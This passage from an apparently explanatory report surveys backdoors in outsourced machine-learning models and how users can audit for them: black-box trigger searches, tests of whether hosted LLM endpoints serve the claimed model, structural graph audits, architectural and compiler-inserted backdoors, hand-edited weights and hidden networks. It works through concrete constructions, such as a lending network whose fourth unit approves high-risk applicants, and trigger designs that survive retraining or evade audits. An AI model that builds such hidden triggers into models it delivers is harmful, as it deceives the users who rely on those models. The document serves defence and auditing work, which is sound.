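Most known backdoors are much less well hidden. A backdoor that makes the model classify any sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign leaves a pattern in the model's answers, and several methods look for that pattern without access to the weights. For each class, they usually search for a small change that makes the model assign many different images to that class.

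*Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong et al., 2021) introduced B3D, an early method of this kind, and tested it on hundreds of models. B3D uses a set of clean images to reconstruct the trigger for each class. It needs the model's confidence scores, which many services do not return.

Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, removed that requirement with a method that uses only the final label. It changes images until they approach the boundary of the class under suspicion, and estimates from many queries which pixels matter most. In a clean model, the important pixels tend to be spread out. In a backdoored one, they often cluster where the trigger belongs, producing a high peak in the map of changes. A single image is unreliable, since about 47% of the peaks for backdoored classes were no higher than those for clean classes, so the method takes the highest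 peak over several images. If the images behave independently, the chance that six of them all miss the backdoor is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. The method then flags any class whose peak is far above those of the other classes.

Guo and colleagues tested 240 backdoored and 240 clean models on each of three image datasets. They correctly identified 91.7% of the backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on the other two datasets, and wrongly flagged 0.8% to 4.6% of the clean models. The method stops working when the trigger is large, or when the attacker plants triggers for three or more of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, because the backdoored classes then no longer stand out from the rest.

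Even at these error rates, most alarms could be false if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor of the kind AEVA can find. At the CIFAR-10 rates, AEVA would correctly flag about 92 of the 100 backdoored models in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 455 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

### DeBackdoor

Popovic and colleagues start from a list of trigger types, such as a patch, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, a colour filter or a slight warping. For each type and each target class, a program starts with a random trigger and changes it step by step. It scores each candidate by

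cASR = average over test images of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability the model gives the attacker's class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. The score is a smooth version of the attack success rate, the share of images that the trigger sends to the chosen class. Smoothness helps because a slightly better trigger may raise the probabilities without yet changing any labels. The program sometimes accepts a worse candidate, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with the first mediocre trigger it finds. This technique is called simulated annealing.

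Popovic and colleagues found that 32 clean images and 10,000 steps were enough in their experiments. This requires about 320,000 model evaluations per class, or 3.2 million for a ten-class model. With a sealed file, the evaluations take roughly a minute per class on one graphics processor. A hosted service might charge for every query, and the provider would see millions of nearly identical images from one customer.

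On four datasets, the method found between 74% and 100% of the models backdoored with patches, blended patterns or filters, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean ones. It also found every model whose trigger was a natural feature, such as a green meadow behind a ram, with no false alarms. It perfectly separated clean models from those backdoored with warped triggers, which change each image differently, while AEVA did little better than chance on them.

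The perfect results mean that some threshold on the score separates the two groups of models, but a user with one model has to choose the threshold in advance. Popovic and colleagues use 95% as their standard. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise to the image, the best triggers they found in backdoored CIFAR-10 models scored only 75% on average, compared with 16% in clean models. A 95% threshold would miss many of these backdoored models. A lower threshold would flag clean models for handwritten digits, which scored close to 100% because the patch could cover 10 × 10 of the 28 × 28 pixels and draw over the digit. A user would need a different threshold for each trigger type, and setting these properly requires example models that this user doesn't have.

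A trigger that scores highly is still useful, because the user can apply it to new images and see how the model classifies them. But this doesn't show who planted the trigger, if anyone did. Some classes, such as the digit 8, are naturally easy to imitate. A provider may also plant a trigger as a watermark, to prove later that a copied model is its own, and the user cannot tell from the search whether a trigger is a watermark or a malicious backdoor.

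Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which detects the attacks described in its list and may miss new kinds. They also argue that attackers cannot easily avoid the method, because every backdoor must have a trigger that works. The signature backdoor has such a trigger, but the score cannot guide the search to it, because every candidate without a valid signature leaves the model's ordinary answer unchanged. Simulated annealing is guaranteed to find the best trigger eventually, but for this backdoor that would take about as long as guessing a valid signature.

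### Is the hosted model the one advertised?

A customer may also ask whether a service is running the model it claims to run. This question is easier because there is something to compare the answers with. Gao and colleagues collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. If S(P, Q) is the average similarity between an answer from the trusted copy P and one from the service Q, they estimate the distance

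S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 S(P, Q)

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Their measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, they repeatedly draw both sets from the trusted copy, or shuffle the answers between the two sets. They set the false alarm rate at 5%.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes in precision or added watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect 16-bit weights used in place of 32-bit ones. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a swap to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps between similar models.

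The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that a provider who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning a public model may leave traces in the model's ordinary answers.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. At a 5% false alarm rate, one would expect one or two flags if all 31 served those weights. Some of the 11 were further from the published weights than a different model would have been. The test doesn't show why an endpoint differs, and a software error can have the same effect as a deliberate substitution.

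*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The paper compares three of them with the official models on four benchmarks. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples collected.

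A provider can also make the difference harder to detect by using the substitute for only some answers. If a random 10% of the answers come from the substitute, the distance above falls to 1% of its full value, because it depends on the square of the share. A rough calculation suggests that the tester then needs about 25,000 answers instead of 250. As with accuracy tests, testing with ordinary prompts can't detect a model that differs only when a trigger is present.

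### Why a custom model is harder to check

These tests need a trusted reference, such as the weights Meta published for a Llama model or OpenAI's own service for GPT-5. A model that a provider trains for one customer exists nowhere else, so the customer has no reference to use as P.

If the customer trained a similar model, comparing the two would probably produce a false alarm. Honest training runs with different random seeds produce different models, and a test sensitive enough to detect a single pass of fine-tuning would probably flag that difference.

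To find out whether a service has changed, a customer can compare its current answers with those from an earlier date, as Gao and colleagues suggest. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the customer only needs to save some questions and answers and repeat the questions later. This can show that a provider replaced the model after an audit, but not whether the first version was what the provider claimed. A provider that keeps logs could also recognise the old questions and send them to the old model.

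A sealed copy of the hosted model would be a better reference. The customer could search the copy for triggers offline, then put new questions to both the copy and the service and compare the answers. The provider couldn't prepare for those questions by looking at its logs.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. An auditor who can only send queries can't use the model's weights and internal signals to guide the search for failures, and can't examine how the developer built the model. The signature backdoor is a strong example, because no efficient set of queries reveals it, but someone who can read the model may find the verifier quickly.

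The evidence from ordinary backdoors is less one-sided. Guo and colleagues found that AEVA, which sees only labels, did about as well as two methods that use the weights. Popovic and colleagues found that DeBackdoor did better than several methods that use the weights in most of their tests, though they took most of the figures for the competing methods from an earlier paper. They still call access to the weights fundamentally helpful, and blame the weaker results on the assumptions those methods make about triggers. Access to the weights cannot make an audit worse unless it leads the auditor to skip the black-box tests.

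Black-box tests are most convincing when they find a trigger. If the trigger reliably changes the model's answers on new images, the user can demonstrate the fault to the provider or a court without knowing the model's internals. A failed search is evidence only about the kinds of trigger it covered, and the detection rates in these papers are averages over attacks that researchers chose. Users who can't find a trigger may still weaken its effect by averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of each input.

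Querying tests the deployed system, which reading the weights may not, because a provider can show an auditor clean weights and run something else on its servers. Access to the weights also makes black-box testing more useful, since an auditor who has inspected them can use them as a trusted reference and test whether the hosted service matches.

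## What does a check of the architecture rule out?

A user who can read the delivered file, rather than only query the model, can carry out a structural audit, comparing the model's architecture with the one they specified. If the model passes, the user knows that it computes F_θ′ for the specified architecture F and some weights θ′. This rules out any behaviour that F can't produce, whatever its weights, but it doesn't restrict the weights themselves.

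### How to carry out a structural audit

The audit needs a reference, ideally the user's own definition of the network. For the digit classifier with 79,510 parameters described earlier, the file should contain two tables of weights (100 × 784 and 10 × 100) and two lists of biases (100 and 10). If a provider added a small trained detector, with one unit that reads a 3 × 3 corner of the image, the detector would add at least nine weights and a bias, bringing the total to 79,520 or more.

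The user next lists the operations in the model. This classifier needs only multiplication, addition and the ReLU, so it should not contain an equality test or an exponential function.

Finally, the user compares the whole computational graph, which records every operation and how they connect. ONNX, an open file format for trained models, stores a model as this kind of graph. A program can work back from the output to the input, checking that each operation matches the reference, has the same settings and constants, and takes its inputs from the same places. Both graphs should come from the same export tool with the same settings, because export tools often merge or rearrange operations for harmless reasons.

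The comparison has to cover the whole graph because a trigger detector may contain no trained numbers. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, give an example from HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a model scanner. They asked ChatGPT to add a backdoor to a small network that decides whether a camera image shows a person. If the four pixels in the top left corner are pure red, the new code discards the network's scores and reports that nobody is there.

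The clean and backdoored versions declare the same layers and have the same 2,191,170 parameters, so a user who compared only these would find no difference. In the backdoored version's ONNX graph, however, extra branches leave the input, test the three colour channels and rejoin the main path at the output. The viewing tool Netron displays the full graph, but torchviz, another common tool, displays only the parts with parameters and so leaves out most backdoors of this kind.

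### Architectural backdoors and the three ways of using a model

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built the first architectural backdoor, for image classifiers. They replaced a standard pooling layer, which shrinks the network's internal picture of the image, with a version that also receives the original image. The new layer looks for a 3 × 3 checkerboard by calculating

A = avgpool(e^(β·img) − δ)^α × avgpool(e^(−β·img) − δ)^α

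where img holds the pixel values, avgpool averages over a small region, and α, β and δ are constants that the attacker sets. The first factor is large near white pixels and the second near black ones, so the product is large only where both occur close together. The layer adds A to its normal output. Without a checkerboard this changes little, but with one the added values are large enough to disrupt the rest of the calculation.

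The detector has to read the original image because the attacker doesn't know what weights the user will train, and so can't tell what a checkerboard will look like after several layers. The path from the detector to the output should also contain no trainable weights, because they could learn to cancel the detector's effect if it sometimes fires by accident during training.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested the backdoor in three settings. In the first, the user runs the model as delivered. For each attack, they trained 50 models on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images and reported the best one, just as an attacker could choose the best one to deliver.

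| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data, as in BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights edited by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

If the user won't change the model's weights, an attacker gains little from altering the architecture, because poisoning the training data works equally well and leaves no extra structure to find.

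In the second setting, the attacker publishes a classifier for German traffic signs and the user fine-tunes it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A single pass over the new data removed the hand-edited backdoor. The poisoned-data backdoor faded more slowly, and the architectural backdoor kept working. Ring and Divyanshu found the same with their architectural backdoor, which fooled the network on every image with the red square before and after fine-tuning. A backdoor they trained into the weights fooled the network on 73.8% of these images before fine-tuning and 35.7% after. Fine-tuning had in effect removed that backdoor, since the clean network missed people in images with the red square at about the same rate (36.2%).

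In the third setting, the user discards the attacker's weights and trains the same architecture from scratch on photographs of twelve celebrities. Retraining removed both weight backdoors completely. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level, roughly what guessing would give. In the published examples, the network identified every triggered face as Will Smith. The attacker did not choose him, because this design can cause errors but doesn't let the attacker control which wrong answer the network gives.

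### Trigger detectors made from logic gates

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed that limit and most of the others. They build the detector from a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, ordinary network operations can calculate this as

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

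NAND gates can implement any logical rule, so an attacker can use them to detect any chosen pattern and trigger any chosen answer without trained weights.

The backdoor survives retraining by construction. Let d\*(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be the network that the user trains. One version of the backdoored model computes

f\*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d\*(x))

On a triggered input, every score is zero whatever weights f has, so training can't correct the error even if the training data includes triggered images.

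Langford and colleagues implemented twelve types of architectural backdoor, which differ in how they detect the trigger, how they carry the signal through the network and whether the attacker chooses which wrong answer the network gives. On CIFAR-10, all twelve succeeded on 100% of triggered images with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. When the researchers trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random seed, the weights were identical to the last bit, so inspecting only the weights would not reveal the backdoor. Eleven of the types slowed the model by between 3.5% and 8%, much less than the signature verifier slowed ResNet-18. Ten types needed no more than 22 extra lines of code.

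Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, attribute a different result to Langford and colleagues, in which the backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after complete retraining on ImageNet while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. The 2024 version of Langford and colleagues' paper reports neither that figure nor any retraining on ImageNet. A later version, published at a security conference in 2025, may be the source, but nobody should rely on the number without tracing it. The argument above holds for any weights, so the case that the backdoor survives retraining doesn't depend on this number.

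Later attacks have changed the trigger and the target. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) makes the trigger almost imperceptible, but the extra structure is still in the graph, so this doesn't help the attacker against an audit. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) extends the method to language models that process several customers' requests together. The added structure lets one customer read or control the answers to another's request. A test that sends one request at a time would presumably miss this, but a graph comparison could reveal it.

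### Do reviewers notice the extra code?

Langford and colleagues also tested whether people can spot these backdoors by reading code. They recruited eleven people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. Childress and colleagues inaccurately describe these participants as "professional reviewers".

In the first part, participants compared pairs of network definitions, spent a minute on each and chose the one they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored one in 12 of 36 cases. Their reasons were mostly familiarity, simplicity and coding style. The few who noticed the backdoor code tended to dismiss it.

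In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors are and gave participants two minutes to find anything suspicious in a network. The paper gives the success rate as 37% in one place and as "10 out of 55" in another. The 37% comes from the paper's table, whose rows add up to 11 correct identifications in 30 viewings of backdoored networks. The other 25 viewings were of clean networks, and in 10 of them participants suspected something harmless.

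How often participants found the backdoor varied widely between networks. They found the one in EfficientNetV2 in four of five viewings, but the one in GoogLeNet in only one of eight. In another network, the attacker's code used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look exactly like a Latin x, so variables that looked identical were different. Only one of six viewers found this backdoor, although the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters.

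Langford and colleagues treat these results as anecdotal because the sample is so small. Participants also had only two minutes and no clean version to compare with, which made their task harder than a structural audit. With a clean version, an ordinary file-comparison program would have highlighted every added line in all six networks, including the disguised letters. The study is better evidence against relying on a quick read of unfamiliar code than against auditing architectures.

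The researchers gave the same six networks to two chatbots in January 2024. Bard explicitly identified about half of the backdoors, while GPT-3.5 missed nearly all. Both systems are now far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find.

### Scanning public repositories

Some companies look for suspicious graphs automatically. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner from Protect AI, a security company, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) counts unsafe or suspicious issues of every kind in that 352,000, including files that may run harmful code when opened, so the number of architectural backdoors among them is unknown. The survey by Childress and colleagues reads, in its introduction, as if all of them were possible architectural backdoors.

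The survey is more careful later, when it notes that no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the suspicious branches and calls them suspected backdoors instead of confirmed attacks. One example is SoccerTwos, a public model that the scanner labelled as suspicious.

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* says the rule typically looks for a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Many networks without backdoors also have parallel paths, such as the skip connections in ResNets, which carry a signal past one or more layers and make deep networks easier to train. The rule has to distinguish these from backdoors, but the public description doesn't explain how. According to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* entry, the rule marked a model under Nvidia's own account as suspicious in July 2026. This seems more likely to be a false alarm than an attack, but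 the entry gives no evidence either way. A user who gets such a warning should look at the flagged part of the graph and ask the publisher what it does.

### The audited file may not be the program that runs

Before a model goes into a phone or a car, a compiler usually translates its graph into machine code for that device. If the provider compiles the model after the user has audited it, the compiler can add operations that were not in the audited file.

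In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this by modifying TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models, to insert a trigger detector during compilation. The training data, weights and architecture could therefore all be free of tampering. For images, the detector checks a 10 × 10 patch in three colour channels. Each of the 300 values must either equal a reference value or differ from it, according to a secret pattern. The attacker can create the pattern by changing values by a single step, which people can't see. For text, the trigger is the spacing between repeated words, such as "and". A search of the whole of Wikipedia found no matches for the text trigger.

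The backdoor worked on every triggered input and didn't affect accuracy on clean ones. A tester who could only send queries would have no realistic chance of finding the image trigger, which is one of 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The text trigger has only about 4.8 million possible patterns (seven gaps of up to nine words each), so a tester who knew the scheme and had a sealed copy of the model could try them all.

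Clifford and colleagues also examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, which turns machine code back into readable code. The top level of the program looked the same as in the clean version. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program several times that size. Three added functions had descriptive names that might have made a reader curious, but an attacker who delivers only the compiled file can remove the names. Ghidra had already failed to recover names for 114 other functions. The researchers consider detection intractable in general, though possible for someone who knows exactly which attack to look for.

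A digital signature on the compiled file shows only that the file came from someone with the signing key, and that person's compiler may have been compromised without their knowledge. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders can't check.

The user can do better by auditing the graph and then compiling it on their own machine. They still have to trust a compiler, but a provider hired to train one model will rarely control the compiler its customer uses. To plant this backdoor, the provider would have to compromise a tool that many other people also use and inspect.

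### Auditing without a reference

A user who receives only an endpoint or a sealed file cannot audit the model's structure, because they cannot read its graph. Even a readable model is hard to audit if the provider chose the architecture, because the user has no specification to compare it with.

If the provider claims to have used a well-known design, the user can compare the model with a published version. A mismatch is a reason to ask for an explanation, but it may well be innocent, because small differences are common. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet-18 in PyTorch's model library differs from the one in the original paper, and that a popular community version differs from both.

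For a new design, the user has to rely on general rules about what looks suspicious. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output. This rule would catch their own backdoor, but not the GoogLeNet backdoor in the reviewer study, which reads only the network's output scores. When an image seems to share features with three particular classes, that backdoor raises the score of a fourth.

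A user could also forbid combinations of operations that attackers could use as logic gates. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact and 7,709 nearly exact ways to build a NAND gate from four standard operations, so a list of forbidden combinations would never be complete. They also suggest banning long chains of operations without trained weights, with exceptions for known harmless ones. This ban is more practical, but it would reject some honest designs. Architectures found by automatic search are especially difficult to check because they often contain irregular connections and unexplained constants even when nobody has tampered with them.

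A tampered reference is worse than none, because a network with the same backdoor will pass the audit. Suppose a user copies a network definition from a public repository, sends it to an honest provider and gets that network back. The network will pass, and if the copied definition contained a trigger detector, the backdoor will work. Langford and colleagues designed their attack for a similar case, in which the victim downloads an architecture and does all the training in-house. The user therefore needs to write the reference, or check it line by line, before relying on the audit.

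### Using only the provider's numbers

In the strongest form of the check, the user rebuilds the network in their own code instead of comparing architectures, and loads only the weights from the provider. The user never runs the provider's graph, so any branches or custom layers in it have no effect.

The loading program should require every table of numbers to have the expected name and shape, and reject the file if any table is missing or unexpected. The user also needs to supply the code that prepares the inputs and the code that interprets the outputs, since either could contain a trigger detector. After compiling the network, the user should repeat the accuracy test on the version they will use.

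Even opening the weights file can be dangerous. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has traditionally stored models in a format based on pickle, which can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two malicious models of this type on Hugging Face that the site's scanner hadn't flagged, probably because they used an unusual form of compression. According to the blog Hive Security, PyTorch 2.6 and later versions normally load only numbers and a few safe data types. A file format that can't contain code is safer still.

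A rebuild can also remove a backdoor from a model's architecture. With the perfect trigger detectors that Langford and colleagues describe, the weights are the same as a clean network's, so the rebuilt model should be equally accurate. Weights trained around a less precise detector may have adapted to it slightly. If accuracy collapses, the weights depended on something the rebuilt model lacks, and the provider should explain what.

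The table shows how each method deals with the main attacks.

| Attack | Layer list and parameter count | Full graph comparison | User's code, provider's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra branch with trained weights | Detects it | Detects it | Removes it |
| Trigger detector without weights | Can miss it | Detects it | Removes it |
| Code that runs when the file opens | Misses it | Misses it | Removes it if the file can hold only numbers |
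| Backdoor from the provider's compiler | Misses it | Misses it | Removes it if the user compiles the model |
| Backdoor in an architecture the user copied | Misses it | Misses it | Leaves it |
| Compromised compiler or hardware on the user's side | Misses it | Misses it | Leaves it |
| Backdoor in the weights | Misses it | Misses it | Leaves it |

Loading only the ResNet-18 weights would exclude the signature verifier that Ngo and colleagues attached. But the backdoored networks from BadNets would pass every check in the table, because their backdoors are in the weights.

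Some weight backdoors depend on what the user does after the audit. Clifford and colleagues cite an attack by Ma and colleagues that stays inactive while the weights have full precision and becomes active when the user rounds them to make the model smaller and faster, a common step before putting a model on a phone. A user who plans to round the weights should therefore search the rounded model for triggers, because a search of the original could miss this kind of backdoor.

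## Why can a model with the right architecture still hide a backdoor?

An architecture defines a family of functions F_θ, one for each choice of the weights θ. Every function in this family passes a structural audit, even one that classifies ordinary inputs correctly and triggered inputs wrongly, if the family contains one. A weight backdoor is a choice of θ that gives such a function.

As Gu and colleagues point out, the provider can't add a separate trigger detector alongside the classifier, so the specified layers have to both classify inputs and detect the trigger. It isn't obvious that any choice of weights lets them do both.

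If the digit attack that moves every digit up by one were built from separate parts, it would need two complete classifiers, one with its labels shifted by one, and a detector to choose between them. Going by its published layer sizes, the specified network has about 281,000 parameters, so the two classifiers alone would need about 562,000. The specified network did the work of all three parts and was no less accurate on clean digits.

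### A backdoor in one of four units

A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender orders a network with three inputs, each a measure of risk between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of four ReLU units, and two outputs, "refuse" and "approve". The lender wants to refuse anyone whose total risk is above 1.5. The specified network has 3 × 4 + 4 + 4 × 2 + 2 = 26 parameters.

The provider uses three of the units for the task. Each one copies an input, and the output layer computes

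refuse = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and approve = 1.5

The fourth unit computes

h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

and the provider connects it to the "approve" output with a weight of 20. If ordinary applicants never have a total risk above 2.5, h₄ is zero for all of them, and the scores are exactly what they would be without the fourth unit. At (1, 1, 1), h₄ is 0.5, which adds 10 to the "approve" score.

| Applicant | h₄ | Refuse | Approve | Decision |
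|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | Approve |
| (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Refuse |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 3 | 11.5 | Approve |

The lender audits the model and finds nothing wrong. The file contains what the lender ordered, which is a 4 × 3 table, four biases, a 2 × 4 table and two more biases, and the graph uses only multiplication, addition and the ReLU.

With only three inputs, the lender could find this backdoor by testing points spread evenly over the whole range, since about 1.5% of them fall in the corner where the decision flips. This gets much harder as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and a threshold of 9.5, the extra unit would respond to only about one point in 3.7 billion.

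### From one unit to a block of weights

The same idea works for larger detectors. Suppose the classifier needs a units in each layer and the detector needs b. In a specified layer with a + b units, the provider can arrange the table of weights in blocks:

| | From classifier units | From detector units |
|---|---|---|
| To classifier units | A | 0 |
| To detector units | 0 | B |

A holds the classifier's weights and B holds the detector's. The zeros keep the classifier and detector separate until the last layer, where the detector adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class. A fully connected layer allows any table of weights of the right size, including this one. If the detector needs fewer layers than the specification has, a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and no bias in each extra layer can pass its result on unchanged. The side-by-side design therefore fits the specified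 architecture, as long as the layers are wide and deep enough for both parts.

Qi, Xie and colleagues tested this on standard image classifiers in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They replaced a path one channel wide through VGG-16, a large convolutional network, with a detector of the same shape. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on every triggered image and reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.02%. On ImageNet, it worked on more than 99% of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%.

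Qi and colleagues considered an attacker who overwrites a model on someone else's device, but a dishonest provider could deliver the same weights. Childress and colleagues discuss this attack alongside architectural backdoors, but it changes only the weights. It therefore leaves the graph unchanged, and retraining from scratch would overwrite the altered weights.

Block structure leaves traces in the weights. In *Subnet Replacement* (2021), a short early version of the same work, the attacker sets every connection between the detector and the rest of the network to zero. Between two fully connected layers of 512 units each, a detector one unit wide would leave 1,022 exact zeros among 262,144 weights. Training from random weights rarely produces exact zeros, so a user who looked for them might notice the pattern.

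Other signs of the backdoor are weaker evidence. The lender could notice that the fourth unit never activates for ordinary applicants, but honestly trained networks also contain inactive units. The weight of 20 stands out, but the provider doesn't need one that large. A weight of 4 would still get the applicant at (1, 1, 1) approved, with a score of 3.5 for "approve" against 3 for "refuse".

### What poisoned training data do to the weights

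A provider who poisons the training data doesn't decide which units will carry the backdoor. For each triggered example, training changes the weight from unit j to output k by

−η × eₖ × hⱼ

where η is the step size, eₖ is the error at output k, and hⱼ is the unit's response to the example. Every unit that responds takes part of the correction, including units that the network needs for ordinary inputs. In the lender's network, the three task units each respond with 1 at (1, 1, 1) and the fourth with only 0.5, so training would change the task units' outgoing weights more. Clean examples then push some of these changes back. Nothing in the loss rewards keeping the classifier and the detector apart, so one would expect the backdoor to end up spread over many units that also do ordinary work.

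In the BadNets digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to do nothing except recognize the trigger. They found none in the traffic sign networks, possibly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build up its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer of a sign network, three groups of units responded only when the trigger was present.

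Gu and colleagues tested whether these groups carried the backdoor by multiplying the groups' incoming weights by 20, then retraining the final layers on Swedish signs. The change lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%. Training had apparently spread the backdoor out in the early layers and concentrated it near the output.

### Weights set by hand

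A provider can also train the model honestly and add the backdoor afterwards. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this by editing the weights directly, without changing the architecture or training on poisoned data. They first show that a single ReLU unit with suitable weights and bias can act as a NOT, AND or OR gate. Their smallest example uses two units to raise the score of one class when input x₁ is off and input x₂ is on. These gates are ordinary units with unusual weights, whereas the logic gates in Langford and colleagues' architectural backdoors are extra operations that appear in the graph.

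The attacker has to find units in the trained network to repurpose without losing much accuracy. Hong and colleagues found that disabling any one of about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network reduced accuracy by less than 5%. This gives the attacker many filters to choose from, although disabling many at once would do more damage because filters often have overlapping functions.

The attack worked on at least 96% of triggered images across four datasets and four architectures, and lowered accuracy by up to about three percentage points. On handwritten digits, a fully connected network's accuracy fell from 97% to 94% or 95%, while poisoning the training data instead did not lower it. On faces, the edited network was slightly more accurate than the original. The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample images and between a few minutes and an hour, so a provider could add the backdoor long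 after training had finished, and a user who inspected the training data would find nothing wrong.

Hong and colleagues motivate the attack with the universal approximation theorem, which states that neural networks can approximate any function as closely as desired. The theorem assumes the network can be as large as necessary, but a user who specifies an architecture fixes its size, so the theorem doesn't show that a backdoor fits in that architecture. The experiments are better evidence because they show that several ordinary architectures can contain one.

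### A second network in the same weights

The weights of one network can also hold a second network. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained one set of weights to perform a public task in its original order and a secret task when rearranged within each layer. A secret key specifies the rearrangement, and anyone who runs the file as delivered gets only the public network.

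The experiments used ResNet50 and added no parameters to the layers that the two networks share. ResNet50 reached 94.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained alone, and between 94.00% and 94.36% when it shared its weights with one other task. The table gives the results for all four tasks at once.

| Task | Trained alone | Four tasks in one set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% |
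| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.14% | 74.89% |
| House numbers | 97.94% | 97.73% |
| German traffic signs | 97.61% | 97.52% |

The second network works only after someone rearranges the model's weights. No input activates it, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. Guo, Wu and Weinberger's example is an industrial spy who smuggles a company's secret model out inside a public one. Childress and colleagues say a "tiny pixel key" triggers the hidden classifier, but that doesn't match the original paper. The method is relevant to outsourced training because it shows that a user who knows a model's architecture and parameter count can tell little about what else its weights can do.

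A structural audit would catch the version of the method that uses batch normalization, as ResNet50 normally does. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside the network with stored averages, and each hidden network needs its own set, so the model would contain extra averages that don't match the specification. Group normalization stores no averages, so an auditor would find nothing extra, but hiding more networks reduced accuracy more than with batch normalization. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.35% for one task to 90.04% for four.

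Rearranging a network's weights can have a large effect even when nobody has hidden anything in it. Guo, Wu and Weinberger honestly trained a network on CIFAR-100, then searched for an order of its weights that would classify CIFAR-10 images. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of them correctly. So a user who found a useful second network this way would have little reason to accuse the provider of hiding it.

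### A signature verifier in four layers

The signature backdoor needs a much more complicated detector than a sticker does. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can still take the form of a shallow network. They use a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A signature σ for a message m is valid if it satisfies several equations of the form

m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q)

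where the tables Aᵢ and numbers yᵢ belong to the public key, and "mod q" means that two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of q. The verifier has four layers:

1. The first multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. The second adds up these products with weights from the public key, subtracts yᵢ to get a number z, and computes sin(πz/q). This is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q.
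3. The third turns values close to zero into 1 and all others into 0.
4. The fourth outputs 1 only if every equation has passed.

Placing the verifier beside a classifier of depth d gives a network of depth max(d, 4), so a classifier with four or more layers gets no deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for signature schemes in general, with some other constant in place of 4. The provider replaces the signature with a full record of its verification steps, so the network only has to check many small steps in parallel and confirm that all are correct.

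The formula covers depth but not width. The first layer needs one unit for every pair of message and signature bits, so a 1,000-bit message and a 1,000-bit signature would require a million units. If the provider added these to the specified network, the audit would find tables of the wrong size. The backdoor passes the audit only if the specified layers already have that much spare width. Convolutional layers are probably even less suitable, because they apply the same small filter everywhere and don't allow arbitrary connections.

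The four-layer version also uses step functions and sines, so a specification that allows only ReLU units excludes it as written. It doesn't exclude signature verifiers altogether. For any whole number t,

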